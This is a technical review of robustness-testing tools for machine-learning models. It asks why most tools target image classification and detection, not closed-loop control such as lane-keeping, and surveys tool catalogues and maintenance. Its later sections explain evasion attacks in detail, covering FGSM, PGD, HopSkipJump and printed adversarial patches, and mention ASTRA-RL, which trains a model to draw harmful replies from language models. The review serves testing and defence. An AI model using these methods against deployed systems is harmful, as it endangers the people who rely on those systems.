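# Tools for testing machine-learning applications against faults and attacks, and why most of them target classification and detection instead of control

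## What the tools do, and how a control task differs from a classification task

Robustness testing of machine-learning software means deliberately corrupting a trained model's inputs, training data or internal numbers and recording how its behaviour changes. Many free tools automate this. In the introduction to *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, which describes an experiment on a simulated self-driving car, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) remarked that such tools had proliferated with "a general preference for classification and detection tasks". They cited *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, in support.

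The survey supports the remark, but less directly than the citation suggests, because it counts papers rather than tools and stops in mid-2019. Zhang and colleagues found 119 papers on testing supervised learning (where a model learns from examples with known answers), three on unsupervised learning and one on reinforcement learning (where a model learns by acting and collecting rewards). They give no figure for classification, but note that a large number of papers focus on it. They also class control as reinforcement learning, which is a little misleading here. A network that copies a human driver's steering learns by supervision but still performs a control task, and the survey describes more than a dozen papers on testing autonomous vehicles. One in 144 is therefore probably too low a figure for control, even if the general picture was right.

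### Three tasks

A classification task assigns each input one label from a fixed set. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, takes a photograph and returns a score for each possible sign. MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025), which documents a common interface for testing tools, represents the correct answer in the same form, with one number per class. If there are four classes, a picture of the third has the label [0, 0, 1, 0]. A model might output [0.1, 0.0, 0.7, 0.2], which is correct because the third score is the largest.

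In a detection task, the model must locate and label each object in an input. A pedestrian detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a label and a score.

In a control task, an agent repeatedly chooses actions to steer a system whose next state depends on those actions. Lane-keeping is the usual example. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes the common design, in which a network such as Nvidia's DAVE-2 predicts a steering angle from a single image taken by a camera on the car. The network is trained on images paired with a human driver's commands. An agent's policy is the function from what it observes to the action it takes. On any one image, the lane-keeping policy hardly differs from the sign classifier, since both turn a picture into numbers, but the policy's output affects the next image it receives, while the classifier's does not.

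The standard way to write this down is the Markov decision process, which Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give as a tuple $(S, A, R, P)$. $S$ is the set of states: for lane-keeping, the car's position, heading and speed, along with the road. $A$ is the set of actions, here the steering angles. The transition function $P$ takes a state and an action to the next state, possibly with some randomness. The reward function $R$ attaches a number to each such step, say a small bonus for every metre driven near the middle of the lane. Usually the policy $\pi$ does not have access to the whole state, so there is also an observation function $O$, which for the car yields the camera image. The loop is then

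$$a_t = \pi(O(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t).$$

An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end condition, such as arrival or a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards received during the episode.

A classifier $h$ takes its inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ from a dataset, so $h(x_1)$ has no effect on $x_2$. If a tester disturbs one input, the classifier gets at most one answer wrong. With the same disturbance, the driving policy may output a different action $a_t$, which puts the car in a different state $s_{t+1}$ and changes every later camera image, even though the tester has touched none of those images. The policy can sometimes recover. On a straight road, for example, the next image shows the drift, and the policy can steer back. Feedback can therefore correct an error or magnify it, and the size of the one wrong output does not determine which will happen.

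### Faults, attacks and natural changes

The tools simulate disturbances from three kinds of sources. Accidental faults come from defective hardware or buggy software. Piazzesi and colleagues, for instance, treat anything that changes a network's weights or neuron values while it runs as a software fault. Fault injection means deliberately causing such faults to see how the system behaves. The difficult cases are silent data corruptions, where the output changes but no component reports an error.

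Attacks require an adversary. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes an input at run time so that a trained model gives a wrong output. A poisoning attack alters the training data and can plant a hidden trigger for the adversary to use later. An extraction attack builds a copy of a proprietary model from its answers. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of attacks and defences, also lists inference attacks, which recover information about the training data. Extraction and inference attacks steal information without causing the model to make errors, so a tester concerned with safety can mostly ignore them. An attack is white-box if the adversary can read the model's parameters and black-box if not.

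Evasion attacks come with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \varepsilon.$$

With $p = \infty$ the budget caps the change to any single pixel, with $p = 2$ it caps the Euclidean distance between the two images, and with $p = 0$ it caps the number of pixels that may change. Zhang and colleagues call a model locally robust at $x$ if $h(x') = h(x)$ for every $x'$ within the budget. This definition works well for labels, but almost any change to the image shifts a steering angle slightly, so for steering the definition is useless without a tolerance, which someone has to choose.

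Natural changes, such as fog, rain, glare and ordinary sensor noise, involve neither an adversary nor a broken part. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) produces realistic image changes of this sort, and its *MAITE Interoperability* page explains how to run them through the MAITE interface.

These categories overlap. Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special case of an adversarial attack because both expose a model's sensitivity to particular inputs. That is convenient for building software, but the two kinds of test support different conclusions. An attack searches for the worst input within the allowed limits, while random noise samples typical ones, so a model can withstand a lot of noise and still fail on a small, well-chosen change.

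### The four parts of a testing tool

Each of these tools has four parts. One is an adapter, which wraps the model so that the rest of the tool can call it, regardless of who built the model or in which framework. ART has a classifier wrapper for applying attacks to an existing model, and the HEART library has wrappers that make a model compatible with its attacks and metrics. The available adapters determine what one can test. MIT's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* describes separately developed tools that rarely work together without considerable translation code.

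The second piece is a perturbation generator. The third is the test oracle, the rule for deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct or a failure. The last is a metric, which turns the observations into a number.

| Part | Traffic-sign classifier | Lane-keeping policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Passes in an image, returns one score per sign | Connects the policy to a simulator at every step and resets the car before each episode |
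| Generator | Alters the photograph, or a number inside the network | Alters camera images or internal numbers, at one step or all of them; can also alter the road, the weather or the starting position |
| Test oracle | The highest-scoring sign matches the label | The car stays within a set distance of the lane centre throughout |
| Metric | Share of images classified correctly, with and without the perturbation | Greatest distance from the lane centre; share of failed episodes; return |

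In an invented example, the classifier labels 960 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 610 after the generator adds noise. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as correctness before the perturbation minus correctness after it, so the loss is 0.96 − 0.61 = 0.35. They define correctness as the probability that the classifier's output $h(x)$ equals the true label $c(x)$. The calculation therefore requires $c(x)$, which somebody attached to each photograph before the test began. The perturbation doesn't change this label, since a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign.

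Detection needs one more step, because a predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly. A common measure divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. In an example from MIT's documentation, a predicted box of 11 by 11 pixels contains a true box of 9 by 9, which gives 81/121, or about 0.67. The tester decides how much overlap is enough, then counts as before.

Lane-keeping has no such $c(x)$. The steering angle a human driver chose in a recorded frame is one of many acceptable answers, and once the car leaves the human's path, there is no recorded angle to compare with. The oracle therefore has to evaluate a stretch of driving. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) formalizes this. The test input is a road, the simulator runs the policy along it, a function returns the car's greatest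 distance from the centre line, and the test fails if that distance exceeds a threshold. The verdict is thus derived from a measurement, whereas a classifier's metric is computed by adding up verdicts.

Whether a controller passes a test also depends on the simulator, a problem that doesn't arise when a classifier's output is checked against a photograph's label. Sorokin and colleagues ran one lane-keeping network in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three curves. The network stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

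A control task also needs a different adapter. Gimitest, the tool that Gross and colleagues built to test policies, wraps the environment. It intercepts the simulator's "step" function, which runs at every action, and its "reset" function, which starts each episode. This lets a tester falsify an altitude reading mid-flight or start a simulated spacecraft with too little fuel.

The generator carries over most easily from classification to control. A fog filter or a flipped bit works the same way whatever the network's output means. Attacks that work by lowering the probability of the correct class are the exception, because a steering network has no classes. Piazzesi and colleagues had to present their driving agent to ART as a classifier before they could attack it.

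### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

One can, all the same, test a lane-keeping policy almost as if it were a classifier. The tester plays it a recorded drive, compares each predicted angle $\hat\theta_i$ with the human driver's angle $\theta_i$, and averages the error:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \theta_i - \hat\theta_i \rvert.$$

This is an open-loop test, meaning that the inputs are recorded or fixed and the model's output does not affect the next input. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the inputs it receives next. For cars, closed-loop tests nearly always use a simulator. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) call the two kinds of test offline and online in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, and *Mind the Gap!* (2021) makes much the same distinction between model-level and system-level testing. Zhang and colleagues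 instead use "online" for tests after deployment, such as showing two versions of a web page to different customers.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested three steering networks in both open loop and closed loop, on more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Large open-loop errors always coincided with severe safety violations in closed loop. But many closed-loop violations occurred without a large prediction error, because small errors had accumulated. The researchers then looked for conditions under which open-loop tests could replace the more resource-intensive closed-loop tests, and found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

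Newer models have not closed the gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how leading driving models handle ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short driving plans made from recorded frames, four of the models succeeded on 86–95% of turns. When the same models drove the turns themselves in three simulators that reconstruct real roads, they passed between 9% and 68%, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Nobody had attacked or damaged these models. NAVSIM tests them only in or near positions that a human driver reached, so their own mistakes never put them in worse positions. Inside junctions, one model's plan strayed more than a set distance from the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the recorded positions, and on 12% when it continued from positions it had reached itself.

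Gao and colleagues also nudged the car on turns that three of the models otherwise passed. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry, toward the model's weaker side, made the model fail between a fifth and a third of those turns. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. This complicates injecting faults into a policy, because the harm a disturbance does depends on where in the episode it occurs as well as on its size.

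Some open-loop scores are useful predictors of closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for methods tested both ways. Distance from the human's trajectory was not a useful predictor, and the method with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score of seven. NAVSIM's composite score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight methods. That is a small sample, and the two rankings still differed in places. A very cautious planner came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score.

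*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests leave out accumulating error, interaction with other road users and the ability to recover. Practitioners seem to know this. Respondents to the survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) use open-loop tests mainly for single components, such as perception, and closed-loop tests for decisions in moving traffic. But a closed-loop run takes hours per model and its results vary between runs, while an open-loop test is fast and repeatable. In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues observed that most techniques for testing neural networks were either made for open-loop use or had only been evaluated that way.

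## Which tasks the existing tools support

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) catalogued free robustness tools on the code-sharing site GitHub as of 21 January 2026. They mainly studied how well developers maintain these tools, but they also recorded what kind of system each one tests. None of their categories is for control or reinforcement learning.

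### The 28-tool catalogue

The search started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, including the attack libraries ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. The descriptions and code of all 11 supplied 43 search terms. Each term contributed up to ten projects with the most stars (a star is a user's mark of interest) and up to ten hits from a search of the code itself. Removing duplicates left 334 candidates. To qualify, a project had to be reusable, documented, openly licensed and meant for assessing robustness, which excluded coursework, loose scripts and code that only reproduces one paper's results. Seventeen candidates qualified, bringing the total to 28 tools with the original 11.

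| Kind of system tested | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning models | 13 | 46.4% |
| Traditional machine-learning models | 5 | 17.9% |
| Natural language processing models | 4 | 14.3% |
| Large language models | 3 | 10.7% |
| Federated learning (many parties train one model together) | 1 | 3.6% |
| Graph learning (the data describe a network of linked items) | 1 | 3.6% |
| Vision-language models | 1 | 3.6% |

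It is hard to tell from the two largest categories which tasks their tools support. "Deep learning" describes how a model is built, and it covers steering networks as well as sign classifiers. Each tool is also assigned only one category, so a broad library could include a minor control feature that these figures don't show. The catalogue therefore doesn't strictly measure how many tools are for classification.

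An older, smaller comparison fills part of the gap. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), a review by European Commission researchers and outside experts, compared ten attack libraries as they stood in December 2023. It notes that many of the available tools "focus on image classification". It marks only three of the ten as supporting data other than images: ART, SecML and Privacy Meter, which tests whether a model leaks its training data. A fourth has a question mark. Four of the ten are also among the 28 (ART, Foolbox, CleverHans and AdvBox), and of those only ART is marked as supporting other data. That mark doesn't imply support for control, since data other than images also includes sound recordings and spreadsheets.

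This comparison is small but informative, because Fernández Llorca and colleagues were writing about how to audit self-driving vehicles, and these were the libraries they could offer an auditor. Attacks on control had already been published, and the same review cites one on a vehicle's planner and another on a network that steers directly from camera images. The comparison covers each library's attacks, defences, frameworks and licence, but not whether the library can run a policy in a simulator. The researchers also note a serious shortage of public benchmarks for anything other than vision.

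Evasion attacks make up 89.1% of the attacks in the 28 tools, according to Owotogbe and colleagues, far more than poisoning, backdoor or extraction attacks. That share is less reliable than it looks because it adds up each tool's attacks, counting a well-known attack again for every library that includes it. Two tools, ART and Microsoft's Counterfit, account for 156 of the 585 attacks. Counting rules also differ between catalogues. Foolbox has 55 attacks in this one and 17 in the older one by Fernández Llorca and colleagues, while CleverHans has 18 and 6. Evasion accounts for 84 of the 159 attacks in the older catalogue, or 53%, partly because that catalogue includes libraries devoted to backdoors and privacy. Evasion is the largest group in both, but its share depends on which tools are included. Neither share directly shows which tasks the tools support, because evasion attacks can also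 target a control policy by altering its inputs at run time.

ASTRA-RL, one of the 28, is a toolbox for testing language models and other generative systems, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Robust AI & Reinforcement Learning (ASTRA-RL)*, the documentation from SISL, the Stanford laboratory behind it. It looks like an exception because its name suggests a tool for testing learned policies, but it uses reinforcement learning to train the tester. One model writes prompts, a scorer rates how harmful the target's replies are, and the first model learns to write prompts that draw more harmful replies.

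Adaptive stress testing, which comes from control, searches a Markov decision process for failures that are likely to follow from a harmless starting state. *ASTPrompter* (2024) applies the method to language models and calls it a common technique in autonomous driving and robotics. The catalogue includes this language-model version but none of the original versions for testing controllers.

### What the search could have missed

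Tools for control do exist, such as Gimitest, the policy tester from the previous section, but it is not among the 28. The most likely general explanation for such gaps is the search vocabulary. All 43 search terms came from tools that test robustness, mostly against adversaries. Owotogbe and colleagues give examples that include "model robustness", "graph adversarial attack", "PyTorch adversarial" and the line of code that loads ART. A developer who tests drone controllers may write about falsification, scenario generation or fault injection, and a search for any of those example terms would not find the project.

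The entry criteria explicitly allow stress testing, so they were not the obstacle. But the search covered only Python projects, and the ten-result limit favours well-known projects over small, specialised ones. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and call the result a curated collection rather than a census. They did not estimate what fraction of relevant tools their search terms return.

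Besides tools for image classifiers, the search found tools for malware detectors, graph models and federated learning. Those last three projects all have "adversarial" or "robust" in their titles, so the search could find tools in other fields as long as people there used the same words.

None of the 28 tools in the catalogue is for control. Even if they were a random sample of all tools, this result would be consistent (at the usual 95% level) with a true share of up to about 10%. The sample is not random, and it is biased against including control tools. The catalogue is good evidence that control is rare among tools whose developers speak of robustness and adversaries, but poor evidence of how many control tools exist under other names.

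### Counts of papers from 2019

Two literature reviews from 2019 found almost no research on testing reinforcement learning. Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, searched journals, conferences and digital libraries up to the end of January 2019 and narrowed 1,654 papers to 37. Sixteen of these proposed techniques for supervised learning only, and another 17 for both supervised and unsupervised learning. None targeted reinforcement learning. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues counted one reinforcement-learning paper among 144, but the two counts are only partly independent because the reviews cover many of the same papers.

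Zhang and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning was simply a smaller field by comparing Google Scholar results. The search returned 2.56 million results for "reinforcement learning" and 1.61 million for "supervised learning". This is a crude measure, since a paper on image classification has little reason to use the words "supervised learning", but it makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning was too obscure for testers to notice.

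Here too, the count of zero for reinforcement learning does not mean that no work addressed control. Four of the papers that Sherin and colleagues reviewed used a dataset of recorded driving from the online school Udacity, and another used a search algorithm to test vision-based control systems. Zhang and colleagues also describe AVFI and Kayotee, which inject faults into autonomous driving systems. Some tools for control therefore existed in 2019, but the Udacity papers used recorded data, which on its own allows only open-loop testing.

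Sherin and colleagues found nine tools in the 37 papers they reviewed but could download only three: DeepFool, DeepXplore and DeepConcolic. DeepTest and DeepRoad, which generate altered road scenes for testing driving networks, were not available. Of the three tools they could download, only DeepXplore's evaluation included driving data, along with handwritten digits and malware.

### How long the tools last

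Availability is still a problem in 2026, but the usual problem now is that a tool is online and nobody is working on it. Owotogbe and colleagues call a project active if its main branch changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Of the 28 projects, five were active, 22 were not, and one, PromptBench, had been archived (made read-only by its owner).

The five active tools are ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. ASTRA-RL and LLMart test language models, and SecML-Malware tests classifiers that detect Windows malware. That leaves ART and SecML-Torch as the only maintained, general-purpose tools in this catalogue for anyone who wants to adapt one to a control task. ART is much larger, with 13,057 recorded changes by 109 contributors, compared with 503 by ten for SecML-Torch. It also has institutional backing, since IBM transferred it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation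 in 2020.

To estimate how long tools stay active, the researchers used survival analysis, which can include projects that have not yet ended. The median time from a project's first change to inactivity was 40.6 months. An estimated 92% of projects were still active after one year and 30% after five. The paper also gives a second set of estimates, with a median of 34.7 months. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably covers the time to the last change, while the higher one also includes the waiting period that follows it. Either way, work on a typical tool stops about three years after it starts.

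An inactive tool may still work. Some are small and complete, and an attack that fooled a network in 2020 will fool the same network today. But the tools depend on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, whose interfaces keep changing, so a tool that is not updated may eventually stop running with current models. Popular tools are not always maintained either, and CleverHans, which has the most stars of the 28 (over 6,400), was last changed in 2023.

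An outdated attack can be worse than a crash, which at least alerts the user, because a model that withstands the attack may look robust when a newer attack would break it. Owotogbe and colleagues warn of this false sense of security in safety-critical uses. They advise testers to check a tool against their current framework before relying on it, and to record the exact version of the tool along with the surrounding software. If a safety case cites a robustness test from three years earlier, the tool's name alone is not enough to repeat the test.

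### Government test suites

The catalogue also lacks several test suites government agencies have built or funded, even though these mostly concern images. Dioptra, a free platform from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is missing, perhaps because its Creative Commons licence is not one of the open-source licences the researchers accepted. So a tool can be missing from the 28 for reasons unrelated to its task.

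Dioptra's developers originally built it to measure attacks on image classifiers, though testers could adapt it to other applications such as speech recognition, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. NIST's *Motivation* page still draws its examples from image classification, such as a colourful printed patch placed in a scene to mislead the classifier. The platform is more general. NIST's *Dioptra*, the package description for release 1.1.0, explains that users build experiments from interchangeable parts and can add their own Python code through plugins. It groups the intended uses by who is testing, such as a developer, a buyer or an auditor, rather than by task.

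That design doesn't rule out testing a policy. A tester could presumably write a plugin that starts a simulator, runs an episode and computes the return. But the plugin would contain most of the difficult parts, including the test oracle, and Dioptra would mainly keep the records.

The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme consists of separate tools that can work together through MAITE, the common interface from the previous section. HEART's *Example Notebooks*, which teach testers to use the HEART attack library with MAITE, cover image classification and object detection. One notebook attacks a simple classifier of small photographs with an adversarial patch, and another applies the library to an object detector. These examples show where the developers have put their effort, but they don't prove that the interface can't handle other tasks. The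 evidence is firmer for Armory, a library from Two Six Labs that can draw its attacks from ART. Two Six Labs' *Getting Started* describes Armory as a library that "currently supports image classification and object detection models".

Other parts of JATIC fit control less well for a different reason. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists NRTK, which alters images realistically, and DataEval, which examines datasets. DataEval can look for misleading correlations, remove outliers, estimate the lowest error that any model could achieve on a dataset, and detect differences between training data and the data a model receives in operation. All of these checks need a dataset. A lane-keeping network that learns from a human driver has a training dataset, and DataEval might well find faults in that dataset. However, the dataset does not include the images that result from the network's own steering.

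NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), which built Dioptra, has a self-driving car project called Autonomous Vehicle Vision, which, as the name implies, deals with what the car sees. NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the project's public dataset and testbed for the cybersecurity of autonomous vehicles.

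## Libraries that generate adversarial inputs

ART, Foolbox, CleverHans and Torchattacks all automate evasion attacks. Most of the arithmetic in these attacks works on any network, whatever its output represents. The attacks depend on classification mainly through the quantity they are designed to increase and the rule for deciding whether they have succeeded.

### From a wrapped model to a success rate

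To attack a sign classifier with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a tester first wraps the model. Every wrapper must supply a prediction function and the input's shape, according to ART's *art.estimators* page. It can also record the minimum and maximum input values, such as 0 and 1 for pixel brightness. White-box attacks need another function, which returns the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attack uses it to adjust the image while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Torchattacks takes a PyTorch model without a wrapper, as a code comparison in *adversarial-attacks-pytorch* shows.

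The next step is to choose the loss. For a classifier the usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. Raising $J$ lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. Some attacks instead use the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and try to push this difference below zero.

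The attack then computes the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2015, moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

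$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for clipping. If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original brightness, clipping brings it back to that limit. It also brings values outside the permitted range back into it, and FGSM needs this second clipping too.

Finally, the tester counts the images on which the attack worked. For a test set $\mathcal{D}$, the attack success rate is

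$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x') \neq y \ \text{and} \ \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if not. One minus this rate is the model's robust accuracy. The result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Researchers who test image classifiers often allow each pixel to change by 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.03. The default for both FGSM and PGD on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* page is 0.3, nearly ten times as much, so a tester who leaves the default in place is running a very different test.

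### A worked example

Suppose a classifier looks at three pixels and computes

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 1.$$

It answers "stop sign" if $s$ is positive and "no stop sign" otherwise. For the image $x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4)$, the score is 0.6, so the classifier correctly reports a stop sign. If the model turns the score into a probability in the usual way, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

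$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p)\,(2, -1, 3).$$

Its signs are minus, plus, and minus, so FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the image becomes $(0.38, 0.72, 0.28)$, the score falls to −0.12, and the model no longer detects the stop sign.

FGSM lowers this score of 0.6 by $\varepsilon(2+1+3) = 6\varepsilon$, so any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1 makes it negative. On a linear model, no attack with the same per-pixel limit can lower the score further. PGD with steps of 0.05 takes the score from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0. Its third step would bring each pixel's total change to 0.15, but clipping reduces this to 0.12, so PGD ends at the same image as FGSM. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so recomputing it at each step usually makes the attack stronger.

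Random noise of the same size changes the label much less often. If each of the three pixels moves by 0.12 in a random direction, the label changes only when all three directions are right, which happens one time in eight. In a linear model with $n$ equally weighted inputs, FGSM shifts the score in proportion to $n$, but random changes mostly cancel and typically shift it in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so in such a model FGSM shifts the score about 55 times as far as typical noise of the same size.

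### Attacks that need only the label

HopSkipJump is a decision-based black-box attack, which means it needs only the model's predicted label, not its gradients or class probabilities. It starts from any image that the model labels differently from the original, such as random noise, and uses binary search between the two images to find the boundary where the predicted label changes. There it makes many small random changes and records which of them give the wrong label. The average of the successful changes minus the average of the unsuccessful ones points roughly across the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original. In ART, it repeats this process up to 50 times by default, and each estimate of the direction can use between 100 and 10,000 queries to the model.

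In the three-pixel example, the boundary is the plane $s(x) = 0$. The point on it closest to the original image is about $(0.41, 0.64, 0.27)$, at a Euclidean distance of 0.16. HopSkipJump would approach that point without using the weights.

A steering network has no decision boundary unless the tester sets a tolerance. If the tester counted every angle more than 5° from the original as a failure, HopSkipJump would run, but the distance it reported would depend on that tolerance.

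AutoAttack combines several attacks so that the tester doesn't have to pick one. ART's version runs five by default: PGD, two versions of APGD with different losses, DeepFool, and Square. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and steps towards the nearest class boundary. Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack, without using gradients. RobustBench, which Owotogbe and colleagues describe as a benchmark and public leaderboard for image classification, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

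| Attack | What it needs from the model | Part that presupposes a discrete label |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient of a loss, once | The cross-entropy loss; the sign step and the clipping work for any output |
| PGD | Gradient of a loss, at every step | The cross-entropy loss, as with FGSM |
| AutoAttack (ART's version) | Gradients and class scores | The losses, the class boundaries in DeepFool, and an optional run against every other class |
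| HopSkipJump | The predicted label only | The whole search, since it follows the boundary between labels |
| Adversarial patch | Gradient of a loss, averaged over many placements | The loss for the true class or for the class the attacker wants |

For FGSM and PGD, replacing the loss is enough in principle, but the libraries' interfaces make this difficult. *Gradient-based attacks*, from the documentation for an older Foolbox release, specifies labels as whole numbers from zero up to the number of classes, so there is no natural place for a steering angle. SecML-Torch is more modular and lets a tester choose the loss, optimiser, step size and number of steps separately, but its *secmlt.adv.evasion package* page still specifies the attack's target as a whole number.

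### Detectors and physical patches

A detector produces several outputs for each object, so an attack can raise several losses at once. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has a wrapper for PyTorch detectors with four default losses, listed on its *art.estimators.object_detection* page. They measure errors in the object's class, the position of its box, the decision whether a region contains any object, and the position of the rough candidate regions that the detector proposes first. These losses suit two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. HEART, which extends ART's wrapper, gives an example for DETR, a transformer-based detector, with separate losses for the class, the box coordinates and the overlap between boxes. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2019) found that a detector's task losses play unequal roles, so a tester should record which of them an attack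 used.

Two of ART's four losses concern positions, which are continuous numbers rather than labels. ART's PGD accepts detectors as well as classifiers, so the library can already attack continuous outputs, though only the corners of boxes. Attacking a single steering angle would take simpler arithmetic, so the mathematics of gradient attacks doesn't explain why ART lacks support for steering.

Counting successes is harder for detectors, because one image can contain correct boxes, missed objects and boxes where there is no object. Testers normally report mean average precision. For each class, they sort the predicted boxes from most to least confident and go down the list, marking a box as correct if it overlaps enough with a true box that no earlier prediction has matched. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true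 objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of this area over all classes.

Suppose a detector predicts three boxes in an image with two pedestrians, and the boxes ranked first and third by confidence are correct. Precision is 1 at the first pedestrian and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is about 0.83. If an attack adds a phantom pedestrian with the highest confidence, precision becomes 1/2 at the first pedestrian and 2/4 at the second, and average precision drops to 0.5. But average precision uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes, so an attack that lowered every score without changing the ranking would leave it at 0.83, even though a car that ignores low-confidence boxes might now miss both pedestrians.

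Attacks with a per-pixel budget assume that the adversary can edit the camera's output, whereas an adversarial patch only has to be printed and placed in the scene. The adversary can change the pixels within the patch by any amount, but the patch covers only part of the image, so its area replaces $\varepsilon$ as the budget. To train a patch, ART pastes it into many images at random positions, with rotations of up to 22.5° and sizes from a tenth of the image to all of it, and adjusts it over 500 steps by default. Because the patch is trained to work on average over these placements, it has some chance of working from a new camera angle. ART also includes GRAPHITE, an attack that designs stickers and has settings for viewing distance in feet and object width in inches.

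One of ART's attacks is closer to a control task because it works on video. It trains a texture to mislead an object tracker, which follows one object from frame to frame. The tracker's earlier errors can affect its later ones. But the video is fixed, so the errors never change what the camera films, and the test remains open-loop.

### Regression, and whether ART accepts a policy

ART only partly supports regression, the prediction of a continuous number. Its wrapper for models from scikit-learn, a library of mostly simpler methods, uses mean squared error as its loss. The functions listed on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.regression.scikitlearn* page don't include the loss gradient that FGSM and PGD need. ART also has a wrapper for neural networks, PyTorchRegressor, and NewReleases' *ART 1.11.1* records a repair to it. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the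 gradient attacks accept this wrapper. Its general description allows white-box attacks on any wrapper that supplies a loss gradient, but the FGSM entry names only classifiers, and the PGD entry names only classifiers and detectors.

There is also a mathematical trap. When a tester supplies no labels, ART's FGSM and PGD use the model's own predictions instead. That works for a classifier, because the model is almost never completely certain and the cross-entropy still has a slope. For a steering network $f$ with squared error, the loss and its gradient would be

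$$J(x') = \big(f(x') - f(x)\big)^2, \qquad \nabla J(x') = 2\,\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)\,\nabla f(x').$$

The gradient is zero at the starting point $x' = x$, so FGSM would return the image unchanged, and a careless tester would wrongly conclude that the steering network is perfectly robust. Testers can avoid this problem by starting from a slightly randomised image, or by choosing a target angle and moving the prediction towards it.

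The latest version of ART is 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The project description in PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists the supported tasks as classification, object detection, speech recognition, generation and certification, followed by "etc." The module index in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation also lists wrappers for object tracking, encoding and regression, but none for policies or reinforcement learning.

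That absence is good but not conclusive evidence, because the index is slightly out of date and still includes MXNet, a framework that ART dropped in version 1.20.0. But NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists only two additions, support for newer YOLO object detectors and a new robustness score. A tester can still wrap a policy's network. This is easiest if the policy chooses from a short list of actions, because the chosen action can then be treated as a label. The wrapper passes observations to the network and returns its outputs, but it does not represent an environment or an episode.

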